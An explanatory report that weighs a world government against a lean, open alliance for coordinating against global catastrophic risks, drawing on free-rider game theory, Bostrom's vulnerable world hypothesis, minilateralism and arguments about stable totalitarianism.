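# Alliance or world government: how to coordinate against global catastrophic risks

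## What is the choice between a world government and a lean, open alliance?

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Suppose, for example, that a biologist alters a virus to spread more easily, and it escapes by accident or someone releases it. Within weeks, travellers carry it to every continent. Even a country with excellent hospitals and strict laboratory rules can lose much of its population, because its rules didn't apply to the foreign laboratory where the virus was made. This raises the question of who should monitor such laboratories and who should have the power to close one.

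A world government could inspect any laboratory on Earth and shut it by court order. In a lean, open alliance, a few countries with advanced biology would agree on rules for their own laboratories, hire a small staff to check on them, and admit any country that accepts the same rules. The existing arrangement is weaker than either. A treaty bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first written in 2019, counted three people in the treaty's support unit.

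The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. Rhodes and Kemp set it at the loss of a tenth of the world's population, which would exclude the 1918 influenza. The U.S. Code (2022) sets no number. It defines the term as covering events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization", and its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Existential risk is narrower. The U.S. Code limits it to human extinction, while Rhodes and Kemp also include any drastic and permanent curtailment of society's progress. Under their wider definition, a world tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, so a world government may both protect against existential risks and be one itself.

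### Why each country waits for the other

Protection against these dangers is a global public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. No one can exclude a country from the benefits of smallpox eradication, and one country's safety from the disease doesn't reduce any other's. In *Why Cooperate?*, a talk on the incentives to supply such goods, Barrett (2007) used asteroid deflection, polio eradication, the coordination of international time and the climate as examples. Time is easy to coordinate because states have no reason to abandon a standard once they have one, since no country gains by setting its clocks out of step. With polio or the climate, a country can gain by free riding, which means benefiting from protection without helping to provide it. In a review of Barrett's book of the same title, Anomaly (2009) attributes the problem to national leaders,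 who often have reasons to act in ways that leave every country worse off.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Countries A and B can each run an early-warning programme for new viruses. A programme costs the country that runs it 6 units and, since a warning is useful to everybody, brings 4 units of benefit to A and 4 to B. Each programme is worth having, with 8 units of benefit for 6 of cost. The net results are these:

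| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| **A does not pay** | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If B pays, A gets 4 by doing nothing and only 2 by paying. If B does not pay, A gets 0 by doing nothing and loses 2 by paying. Either way, A does better by doing nothing. B reasons the same way, so both end with 0 when they could have had 2 each, even if neither is foolish or wicked. Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, points out that this is a free rider problem but, strictly, involves no free riding, because nobody has produced anything to ride on. A country can also contribute by giving up a weapon or a dangerous line of research, though its neighbours may find that harder to see than a running programme.

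The result depends on the numbers. If each programme were worth 7 units to each country, A would run one whatever B did. The result also depends on whether the task needs everyone's contribution. David Hume observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Similarly, if the two warning programmes brought each country 8 units together but nothing separately, a country whose partner pays would get 2 by paying and 0 by holding back. It would then have no reason to hold back, though neither country would want to pay first without some assurance about the other. The world has nearly two hundred states, however, and Hume thought that a thousand neighbours could never manage such a project, since each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

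Thomas Hobbes had described a different way out in 1651, a sovereign strong enough to punish. If some authority fined each country in the original table 3 units for not paying, then when B pays, A would gain 2 units by paying and only 1 by doing nothing. When B does not pay, A would lose 2 units by paying and 3 by doing nothing. A would therefore pay in both cases, and so would B. Much of the case for world government applies this argument to states instead of citizens. Hobbes himself did not take that step, because he thought life among sovereign states was far less miserable than life among individuals with no state. The case for an alliance draws more on Hume. It calls for a group small enough for each member to see what the others do, and a task where a member's own contribution makes a visible difference.

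### From a world state to a working group

Catherine Lu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), defines world government as all of humankind under one common political authority. This definition doesn't specify how much power the authority has. An earlier version of the entry calls the strong form a "global leviathan" with supreme powers to make law, carry it out, judge disputes and enforce the result. In this report, the term means a single authority over all of humanity that can make law and enforce it against any state. Most modern advocates, including those who campaigned for the idea after 1945, wanted a federation that kept national governments beneath the world government.

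The word "federation" can describe leagues of states that differ in what members give up and what happens to a member that defects. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe hand their right to make war to a permanent congress, and that they all take up arms against any member who defied it. Immanuel Kant also wanted a league of states to bring perpetual peace, but the federation he proposed in 1795 was much looser. He wrote that it would not "aim to acquire any power like that of a state", and would only secure the freedom of its members.

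Two more arrangements lie between a world state and a loose league. The first is a central body, a single international organisation that has authority over a whole issue without being a world government. Chemical weapons come fairly close to having one in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to check that states keep the ban. It had about 500 staff and some €70 million a year when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed it. The second is a regime complex, which Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, define as a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. On AIDS, for example, the World Health Organization, a joint UN programme, the Gates Foundation and the African Union all have a claim to lead. There is no agreed procedure for deciding whose rules or decisions come first when they conflict. Governments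 have tried to write one into law through the UN Charter, under which the Charter prevails over other treaties. But the European Union's Court of Justice insists that European law and human rights obligations override conflicting international law.

The regime complex is also what exists today. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate the world's response to global catastrophic risks, or even to foresee them. A new alliance would therefore add one more institution to the many that already exist, while anyone who wants a central body would have to persuade those institutions to yield to it.

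These arrangements differ in who may join, how many subjects they cover, how much power the members hand over, and what happens to those who break the rules or stay out. The table places some familiar organisations on each of these four measures. The informal working group in the table is the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies plan how to deflect an asteroid.

| | Who may join | Subjects | Power handed over | Rule-breakers and outsiders |
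|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government | Everyone belongs | All, or at least security | Final authority | It can enforce its law on any state; no one is outside |
| United Nations | Any state that the Security Council recommends and the General Assembly accepts | Almost all | The Security Council can bind members; five states hold a veto | Sanctions or force, if the Council agrees |
| European Union | European democracies, if all members consent | Many | A great deal: its law overrides national law within its fields | Fines, loss of votes; outsiders trade on worse terms |
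| World Trade Organization | Governments that negotiate terms with the members | Trade | Little over new rules, more over disputes | The injured party may raise tariffs; outsiders have no claim to members' terms |
| NATO | European states that all members agree to invite | Mainly defence | Little: decisions need consensus | No formal penalty; outsiders get no promise of defence |
| Asteroid advisory group | Those able to contribute to space missions | One | None | No penalty; outsiders enjoy the same protection |
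| Lean, open alliance | Any state that accepts the rules | One | A few powers, fixed in advance | Loss of the benefits of membership |

An institution can rank high in one column and low in another. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and its agenda is almost unlimited, yet any one of five governments can stop it from acting on matters of war. The Global Challenges Foundation, in *Conclusion*, blames political gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding for holding back the Security Council and other bodies. The EU has a small fraction of the UN's membership but far more authority over its members. NATO deals with a subject as grave as war, yet each ally decides what help to send. The last column is the least reliable, because a penalty has no effect unless someone is willing to apply it. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals court was left with too few judges to hear new appeals because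 the United States had blocked appointments. From then on, a government that lost a case could hold up the ruling by appealing.

Treating "more centralised" as a single quantity therefore causes confusion. A world authority over nuclear weapons alone would cover few subjects but have as much power as possible over them. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an unsigned 2026 post on the blog unifixion, favours something close to this. It argues that the more urgent a problem is, the narrower the task of the body handling it should be, so that lesser causes don't distract that body or reduce trust in it. The post's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The advice about mandates is sensible, but the post overstates the agency's hold over smaller countries. The agency's inspectors work under agreements that states have signed, and it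 refers serious breaches to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

### What "lean" and "open" ask for

A "lean" alliance has a narrow task, a small staff and few delegated powers, but an organization can have any of these without the others. The biological weapons treaty has a tiny staff and almost no delegated powers, yet it bans every hostile use of biology. Negotiators tried to add a system for verifying that the parties comply, but failed in the early 2000s, so this combination was not a deliberate choice. Rhodes and Kemp consider the lack of verification a significant weakness, because the same equipment can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Checking the world's biology laboratories would require a larger staff.

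An alliance is "open" if any state that accepts its rules may join. Some states may still remain outside, and a member can lose its membership because of its conduct. Openness is practical because a closed alliance encourages rivals to form their own, and each new member that follows the rules leaves one fewer place from which the danger might come.

The two aims can conflict. New members bring new interests, and if the club decides by consensus, each of them can hold out for weaker rules. Checking more members also takes more staff. Patrick, in *The New “New Multilateralism”* (2015), describes a similar problem in the Group of Twenty, the forum of the largest economies. Its diversity tended to produce weak agreements, and the United States turned back to the older and more like-minded Group of Seven. The general problem is a trade-off between breadth (how many parties an agreement has) and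 depth (how much it requires of them).

Founders can reduce the conflict by setting the rules before they admit other members. The United States did so in 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement for intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. It began with a handful of like-minded countries, and others could join if they endorsed the founders' norms and priorities. Patrick notes that setting the rules first makes the original mandate more likely to survive as membership grows. But countries that join later have no part in writing those rules, and a large country with its own ambitions may refuse to accept them.

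Political scientists call cooperation in small groups of this kind minilateralism. Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992, and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular in 2009. Naím's *Minilateralism* proposed limiting talks on each problem to the few countries that could together do most to solve it. He called the size of that group the magic number. He put it at about 20 for trade, because 20 economies made up 85 percent of the world's output, about 20 for climate, because the 20 largest polluters emitted 75 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and 21 for nuclear proliferation. He also wanted such deals to stay open to any country willing to follow the founders' rules, so his proposal resembles a lean, open alliance, although he said little about staff or delegated powers.

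Naím's percentages suit some dangers better than others. An agreement that covers three quarters of emissions deals with most of the problem, but one that covers three quarters of the world's laboratories may do little about an engineered virus if the careless laboratory is in the remaining quarter. *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), an Opinio Juris post that mostly agreed with Naím, added that a magic number is of no use until someone knows which states belong in it. In the same debate, the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued that no institution that leaves out China, India, Russia and Brazil can fully deal with the biggest problems, and that some of these countries disagree with the established powers on very large questions.

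The other common name, "coalition of the willing", means a group of states that choose to act together on a particular matter, usually outside any standing organisation. It is a more loaded term because many people associate it with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. David Rothkopf, another participant in the debate, dismissed the Iraq coalition as unilateral action in disguise and defined minilateralism as a "coalition of the influential" instead. The Opinio Juris writer objected that a group's influence may show whether it can get something done, but not whether it has any right to do it or whether its deal will grow into a wider one. Small trade groups, for example, can turn into blocs that fight each other.

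Patrick thinks the growth of these small, flexible groups is good on balance, but he lists many drawbacks. Governments can choose whichever forum suits them, formal organisations lose support, and it becomes harder to hold anyone to account. Members may also end up protecting themselves instead of providing a good that reaches everyone. In 2015 he found little concrete evidence that such groups get better results than formal bodies.

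## Why do some people think only a world government would be enough?

After the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, several prominent thinkers concluded that no voluntary arrangement among independent states could keep the peace for long. In *The Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) argued that either war or civilisation would have to end. To end war, he wanted an international authority that alone could make atomic bombs, controlled the world's uranium and had enough troops to guard both. Once it was in place, he expected nothing worse than occasional brief revolts.

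Albert Einstein argued more generally, in *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), that wars are inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations exist, and that the bomb had only made them more destructive. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but that enough people and books would survive to restore civilisation. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that the broadcaster Raymond Swing had ghost-written the article. In a private letter that November, Einstein (1945) reasoned that sovereignty makes an arms race inevitable, and that the arms race makes war inevitable. Fear of the weapons might deter an attack, but it might also drive a state to start a preventive war.

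Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to hand all their military strength to a world government, with the Soviets writing the first draft of its constitution. After the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, Einstein (1947) proposed in *Atomic War or Peace* to start without them if necessary, keep no military secrets from them, and welcome them whenever they chose to join. He also hoped to limit the new authority to security. The plan resembles a lean, open alliance, except that members would give up all their forces but local police and could never leave. Einstein admitted that this created a risk of civil war.

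Both men thought that if agreement failed, one power might end up ruling the world by force. Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary lead to disarm everyone else, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. He thought this less desirable than a voluntary authority but better than the destruction of civilised life.

No country has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. This doesn't refute Einstein, who declined to say when the next war would come. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would have about a 45 percent chance of avoiding it for 80 years, but only a 5 percent chance of avoiding it for 300. The real risk is disputed. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that the political scientists Kenneth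 Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. If they are right, and the risk keeps falling, war is not inevitable.

### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the worry from the atomic bomb to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one, but Bostrom credits this to luck, since people can't put a ball back.

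His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Keeping the method secret would fail, because other physicists would discover it too. Governments could ban glass, but old pieces would remain everywhere. Sooner or later a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

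The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is now in this condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts. There is also no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, particularly when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

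Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

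He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable. One is "easy nukes", which stands for any technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. The danger depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

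In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful states with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, notably those on submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, so each side would have had a reason to strike before the other did. Bostrom also includes races in which someone uses a risky technology because they fear a rival will use it first. He thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could become a real example.

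In "worse global warming," Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. A great many people would each do slight damage. None could cause the disaster alone, but each would still gain by burning fuel.

Bostrom calls one class of accident "surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their calculations could contain a mistake. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom places an accident in this class only if well-coordinated leaders would also have gone ahead with the activity that caused it.

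### Why Bostrom finds milder remedies insufficient

Technological development would stop only if inventive work ceased almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He prefers slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, governments could discourage new ways of enriching uranium and pay for better disease monitoring. This may delay the danger, but it gives no lasting protection if defence remains much harder than attack.

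Reducing the number of people who want to destroy things would lower the risk only slightly. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and that devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one of them to all 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving their number would prevent the devastation only if it took more than 5,000 people, and the chance of that is about 7.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would act this way, would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

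Ordinary selfishness is just as hard to change. If an action saved people money but would ruin civilisation once half the world did it, Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of income might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 percent to tempt them, that would help only with technologies whose private benefit was between 1 and 2 percent of income.

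Restricting access to materials can stop people from making weapons with plutonium, but it wouldn't work if they could make them with something as common as glass. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die, and one country's caution does little good if another country is reckless.

Bostrom concludes that a general remedy needs two capacities. One is preventive policing reliable enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, even if they have strong reasons to cheat or stay out.

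Bostrom illustrates the policing with a deliberately Orwellian "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software checks the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output. The total would have been about $1.1 trillion in 2019. He thinks the reduction in ordinary crime could more than pay for it.

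National governments could do this policing themselves, but an attack could start in any country that didn't, so global governance would be needed to make sure they all did. Bostrom considers a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. He argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to refuse.

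Bostrom doubts that the world would have time to act if it waited until a black ball appeared. Negotiations can last decades, while a blogger could explain overnight how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and using little of it at first, though he admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk of its own.

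Bostrom offers one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not recommend them. He expressly leaves out the case against them, apart from a brief list of dangers, and warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The strength of his reason depends on how likely a black ball is.

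### A singleton need not be a state

For the purposes of the hypothesis, Bostrom would accept a single superpower as strong global governance, even without a world government, if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Russell suggested something close to this in 1945. Bostrom's broader term for such arrangements is a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

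A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules, such as a ban on war, and otherwise went almost unnoticed. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same values, or one in which everybody follows the same moral code. He imagines a code that tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. As more people adopt it, outsiders have more to gain by joining, until everyone has joined. An open alliance could grow in the same way, but it would become a singleton only if its rules covered enough to coordinate the whole world.

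Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. One of his reasons is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. The trend is not all in one direction, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also thinks a singleton might be permanently stable, which would be a disaster if it were a tyranny.

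### The cases of asteroids and global warming

Dufek starts from a particular danger in *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, arguing that protecting the Earth from asteroids requires a world authority with legitimate power to coerce. A permanent defence system might use nuclear weapons or powerful lasers, and it would have to take priority over other political goals. Nobody in today's overlapping international institutions and agreements could declare an emergency and decide what everyone must then do, and Dufek thinks whoever had this power would in effect be a world sovereign. He doubts such a system could be democratic, since the emergency might never end. His claim is conditional, and he takes no position on whether a world state is desirable.

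One capable country could pay to deflect an asteroid and protect everyone, whether or not other countries helped. Free riding is therefore a smaller obstacle here than it is for the climate. Trust is a greater one, because a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction unless global institutions could create trust. Shared control of the device might create enough trust without a world state.

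The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2019) bases his case for a world government mainly on global warming. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, he argues that treaties can't solve the problem because countries can free ride, but a world government could compel every country to do its share. He wants this government to answer to an elected world parliament. Immanuel Kant objected that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. Tännsjö replies that a world government should leave alone any issue that smaller units can handle.

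Tännsjö sees a worse difficulty in creating a world government. No country wants to give up its army until it trusts the others to do the same, so the problem that makes a world government necessary also prevents states from creating one. He once hoped that countries could gradually transfer forces to the United Nations while it became more democratic, but he now considers that plan naive and too slow. He suggests instead that the members of the Security Council seize power together, deal only with global warming, and later offer democracy to gain legitimacy. The idea came to him in 2018, when he saw the Council meeting at a house in Sweden and realised that it was a group of ordinary people.

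Governments that could agree to abolish their own sovereignty could presumably agree to cut emissions, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Tännsjö answers that they would have to agree to a world government only once, whereas a treaty can break down at any time. But he says the new authority would have no forces of its own at first and would rely on powerful member states. If those states changed their minds, the authority would be no more secure than a treaty.

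Jebari and Adler claim more broadly that a "world system of governance" would reduce most of the extinction risks that researchers have proposed. It would make war between great powers less likely and reduce the rivalry that leads them to take risks with dangerous technology. The Soviet Union, for instance, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and its biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. But Jebari and Adler define the system partly by its effects, which include less war and easier cooperation. A system with those effects would naturally reduce risk, but the definition leaves open which real institutions would have them. The system also need not be a world state. One version, from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, would prevent any state from using its most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agreed.

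### When would nothing less be enough?

Bostrom's four vulnerabilities call for different remedies, and most of them fall short of a world government.

| Vulnerability | What might contain it | When that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Reliable policing in every country | A state refuses, and one attack is enough |
| Safe first strike | An inspected agreement among a few powers, or weapons that can survive an attack | A state can cheat in secret and win outright |
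| Worse global warming | National rules, and an agreement among most large emitters | Large emitters refuse, and no penalty moves them |
| Surprising strangelets | Better risk assessment | Everyone makes the same mistake |

With "easy nukes", the policing needed depends on how far the technology has spread. At first it might require special equipment and expert knowledge. The few countries that had these could screen laboratory staff, which Bostrom thinks could noticeably reduce the risk for some years. Once anybody could use the technology, every country would need very effective policing. A strong coalition might force a small country to comply through sanctions or an invasion, but it could hardly do this to a great power with nuclear weapons. Only an authority that already had far more force than any state could do so. It would be hardest to establish when a great power resisted, because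 the great powers would have to agree to create it or lose a war to it.

For the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom proposes that a global authority dismantle all nuclear weapons and inspect every country, or keep an arsenal of its own in case someone cheats. In the actual Cold War, submarines removed much of the incentive to strike first, and there was no world government. An agreement among the few armed states could also work if inspectors could detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. If they couldn't, each state would have a strong reason to break the agreement first, and the case for a central authority would be much stronger.

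Warming leaves more room for non-compliance. Greenhouse gases take time to reach dangerous concentrations, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and Bostrom accepts that a few may escape punishment. An agreement that covers most emissions could therefore prevent the worst, even if some countries stay out. Accidents like the strangelet one give the least support to world government, because they are defined as mistakes that well-coordinated leaders would also have made. A world government could make the same mistake for everyone.

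Bostrom's best answer to this case-by-case approach is that nobody knows which dangerous technology will come next. Measures against one danger may be useless against another, whereas his two capacities would cover most dangers. Even so, he thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers.

### Is the world really vulnerable?

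The economist Robin Hanson raised several objections in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had not seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, although many people in technology were saying that they could. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either.

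The lack of a trend is evidence against a gradual rise in danger, but only weak evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. A chart of past explosives would have given him no reason to think otherwise. But past data can't show that a black ball is likely either, and Bostrom gives no probability.

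Hanson also warned that extreme cases make bad law. Some unlikely disasters can be used to argue for more government and others, such as a world tyranny, for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He wanted researchers to look for new dangers of global governance as hard as Bostrom had looked for new benefits. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats Bostrom's paper as a complete argument, though Bostrom says it isn't one.

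One argument is that weak global governance already causes harm in ordinary cases. Hughes (2008) pointed out in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that after China tried to cover up the SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization asked countries to report new outbreaks within 24 hours but could not enforce this. Hughes favours a world government, but his example supports a much smaller change, giving a health agency the power to enforce one rule.

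Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He has come to doubt his lifelong belief in a "friendly world", where such catastrophic technologies are extremely unlikely. But he points out that nobody can test this hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. The danger of a technology also depends on what surrounds it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. People can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is, but experts in different fields tend to have very different intuitions.

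Nielsen also suspects there are ways out other than Bostrom's two capacities, but he doesn't discuss them. Instead he asks whether Bostrom's own remedy of surveillance could be made compatible with liberty. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people's other freedoms alone. Bostrom has a similar idea, in which the system would need permission from several independent parties to operate, and each official would see only what they needed. Neither has worked out how to build such a system, or how to stop a government that controlled it from removing the safeguards.

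## What are the dangers of a world government?

Immanuel Kant argued that laws weaken as the territory they govern grows, because people obey distant laws less willingly. A world ruler would therefore have to use force, and people ruled by force sooner or later rebel, so the state would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. Kant was objecting to a universal monarchy, in which one power had absorbed the rest. He considered a world republic correct in theory but settled for an alliance because states would refuse anything more. He admitted that under an alliance, war could break out again at any time.

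The premise about distance looks weaker now, since India has more people than the whole world had in Kant's day and holds regular elections. The lack of a common loyalty is a better reason to expect a world government to rule by force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that a world government would need authoritarian methods unless the world's peoples had much closer social ties.

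Kenneth Waltz argued that national governments have interests of their own, and he expected a world government to pursue its own interests at the expense of the states beneath it. Those states would resist, which might lead to endless civil wars. The philosopher John Rawls likewise expected a world government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with regions fighting for their freedom. If they are right, a world government would replace wars between states with civil wars. These might still be less destructive, since a region that had given up its missiles could not fight a nuclear war.

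### A tyranny with no outside world

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century didn't last. Totalitarian governments tried to remake human behaviour and killed over 100 million civilians. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

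Caplan thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by closing its borders, as North Korea has done, but it then learns little from abroad and may fall so far behind that a foreign power can remove it at little risk. A world state would escape this dilemma because its officials would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival that might invade.

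This argument assumes that outsiders ended past tyrannies and that nothing inside a world state would end one. Caplan concedes that there are few cases to learn from, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. A commenter on his Econlib summary of the chapter (2005) objected that would-be despots use foreign enemies as an excuse to take extraordinary powers, and a world state would have no foreign enemies. Caplan himself cites George Orwell's idea that hostile totalitarian states help to sustain one another.

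*Singleton*, a LessWrong post on the risks and benefits of one world government, doubts that dictatorships are very stable. The post calls this an informal impression and suggests studying isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. That example rather supports Caplan, since the shoguns kept most foreigners out for over two centuries and their rule collapsed within about fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853.

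New technology could solve the problem of succession, which Caplan considers the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. He doubts that better surveillance would make them last much longer, since they already controlled the public without it. The main threat came from secret sceptics who rose within the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day screen such people out, and life extension might keep a dictator in office indefinitely.

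Advanced AI might make a tyrannical world government more durable. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers AI systems that could do almost all human work, including enforcing laws and making the most important decisions. They would have no natural lifespan, and if their goals drifted, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state. Assadi presents this as a way for a civilisation to preserve its values, but a dictator could use it to preserve a tyranny, with much less need for soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

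80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes serious obstacles to a lasting totalitarian regime. The regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. But anyone who captured a working world government would have no outside competition.

### Nowhere to leave for and nothing to compare

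Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, opposes world government partly because nobody could leave it, even if it became corrupt or oppressive. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that people often have more power when they move than when they vote. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. Someone who emigrates does get a different government, so has good reason to choose carefully. Somin also expects voters to understand the world's problems even less well than those of their own country.

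A world government might open the borders between its regions, which would give people more choice on matters left to those regions. Somin concedes this, but notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. Emigration also doesn't protect everyone today, since some refugees can't find a country that will admit them. People who stay may still benefit from others' ability to leave, because a government that fears losing workers and investment has a reason to treat people better.

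Separate governments also limit the damage from a bad policy. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed 30 million people, by the estimate Caplan uses. In 1961 China began buying grain from Canada and Australia, which had not adopted its farming policies. If a single government had imposed those policies everywhere, there would have been no unaffected harvest to buy, and nobody could have seen what had gone wrong by looking at the results of a country with different policies.

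This objection assumes that a world government would sometimes be badly mistaken, which is nearly certain, and that it would apply the same policy everywhere, though it could let regions experiment. Somin replies that there would be no point in creating a world government that didn't impose common policies. For some dangers, a common policy is the whole purpose of having one, since a ban on a deadly experiment gives little protection if some regions can opt out.

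Robin Hanson worries that a society's values and habits could slowly go wrong. He argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak government may be a big reason past societies competed so much. That competition helped useful customs spread, so a stronger government that reduced it could let harmful ones persist. Hanson had long feared that a world government might decay or forbid people to settle other planets, but he doubted that existing forms of government could manage the whole world for long.

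Hanson became more worried about a competent world government. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets help choose policies. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals while people lived comfortably and the human population declined towards extinction.

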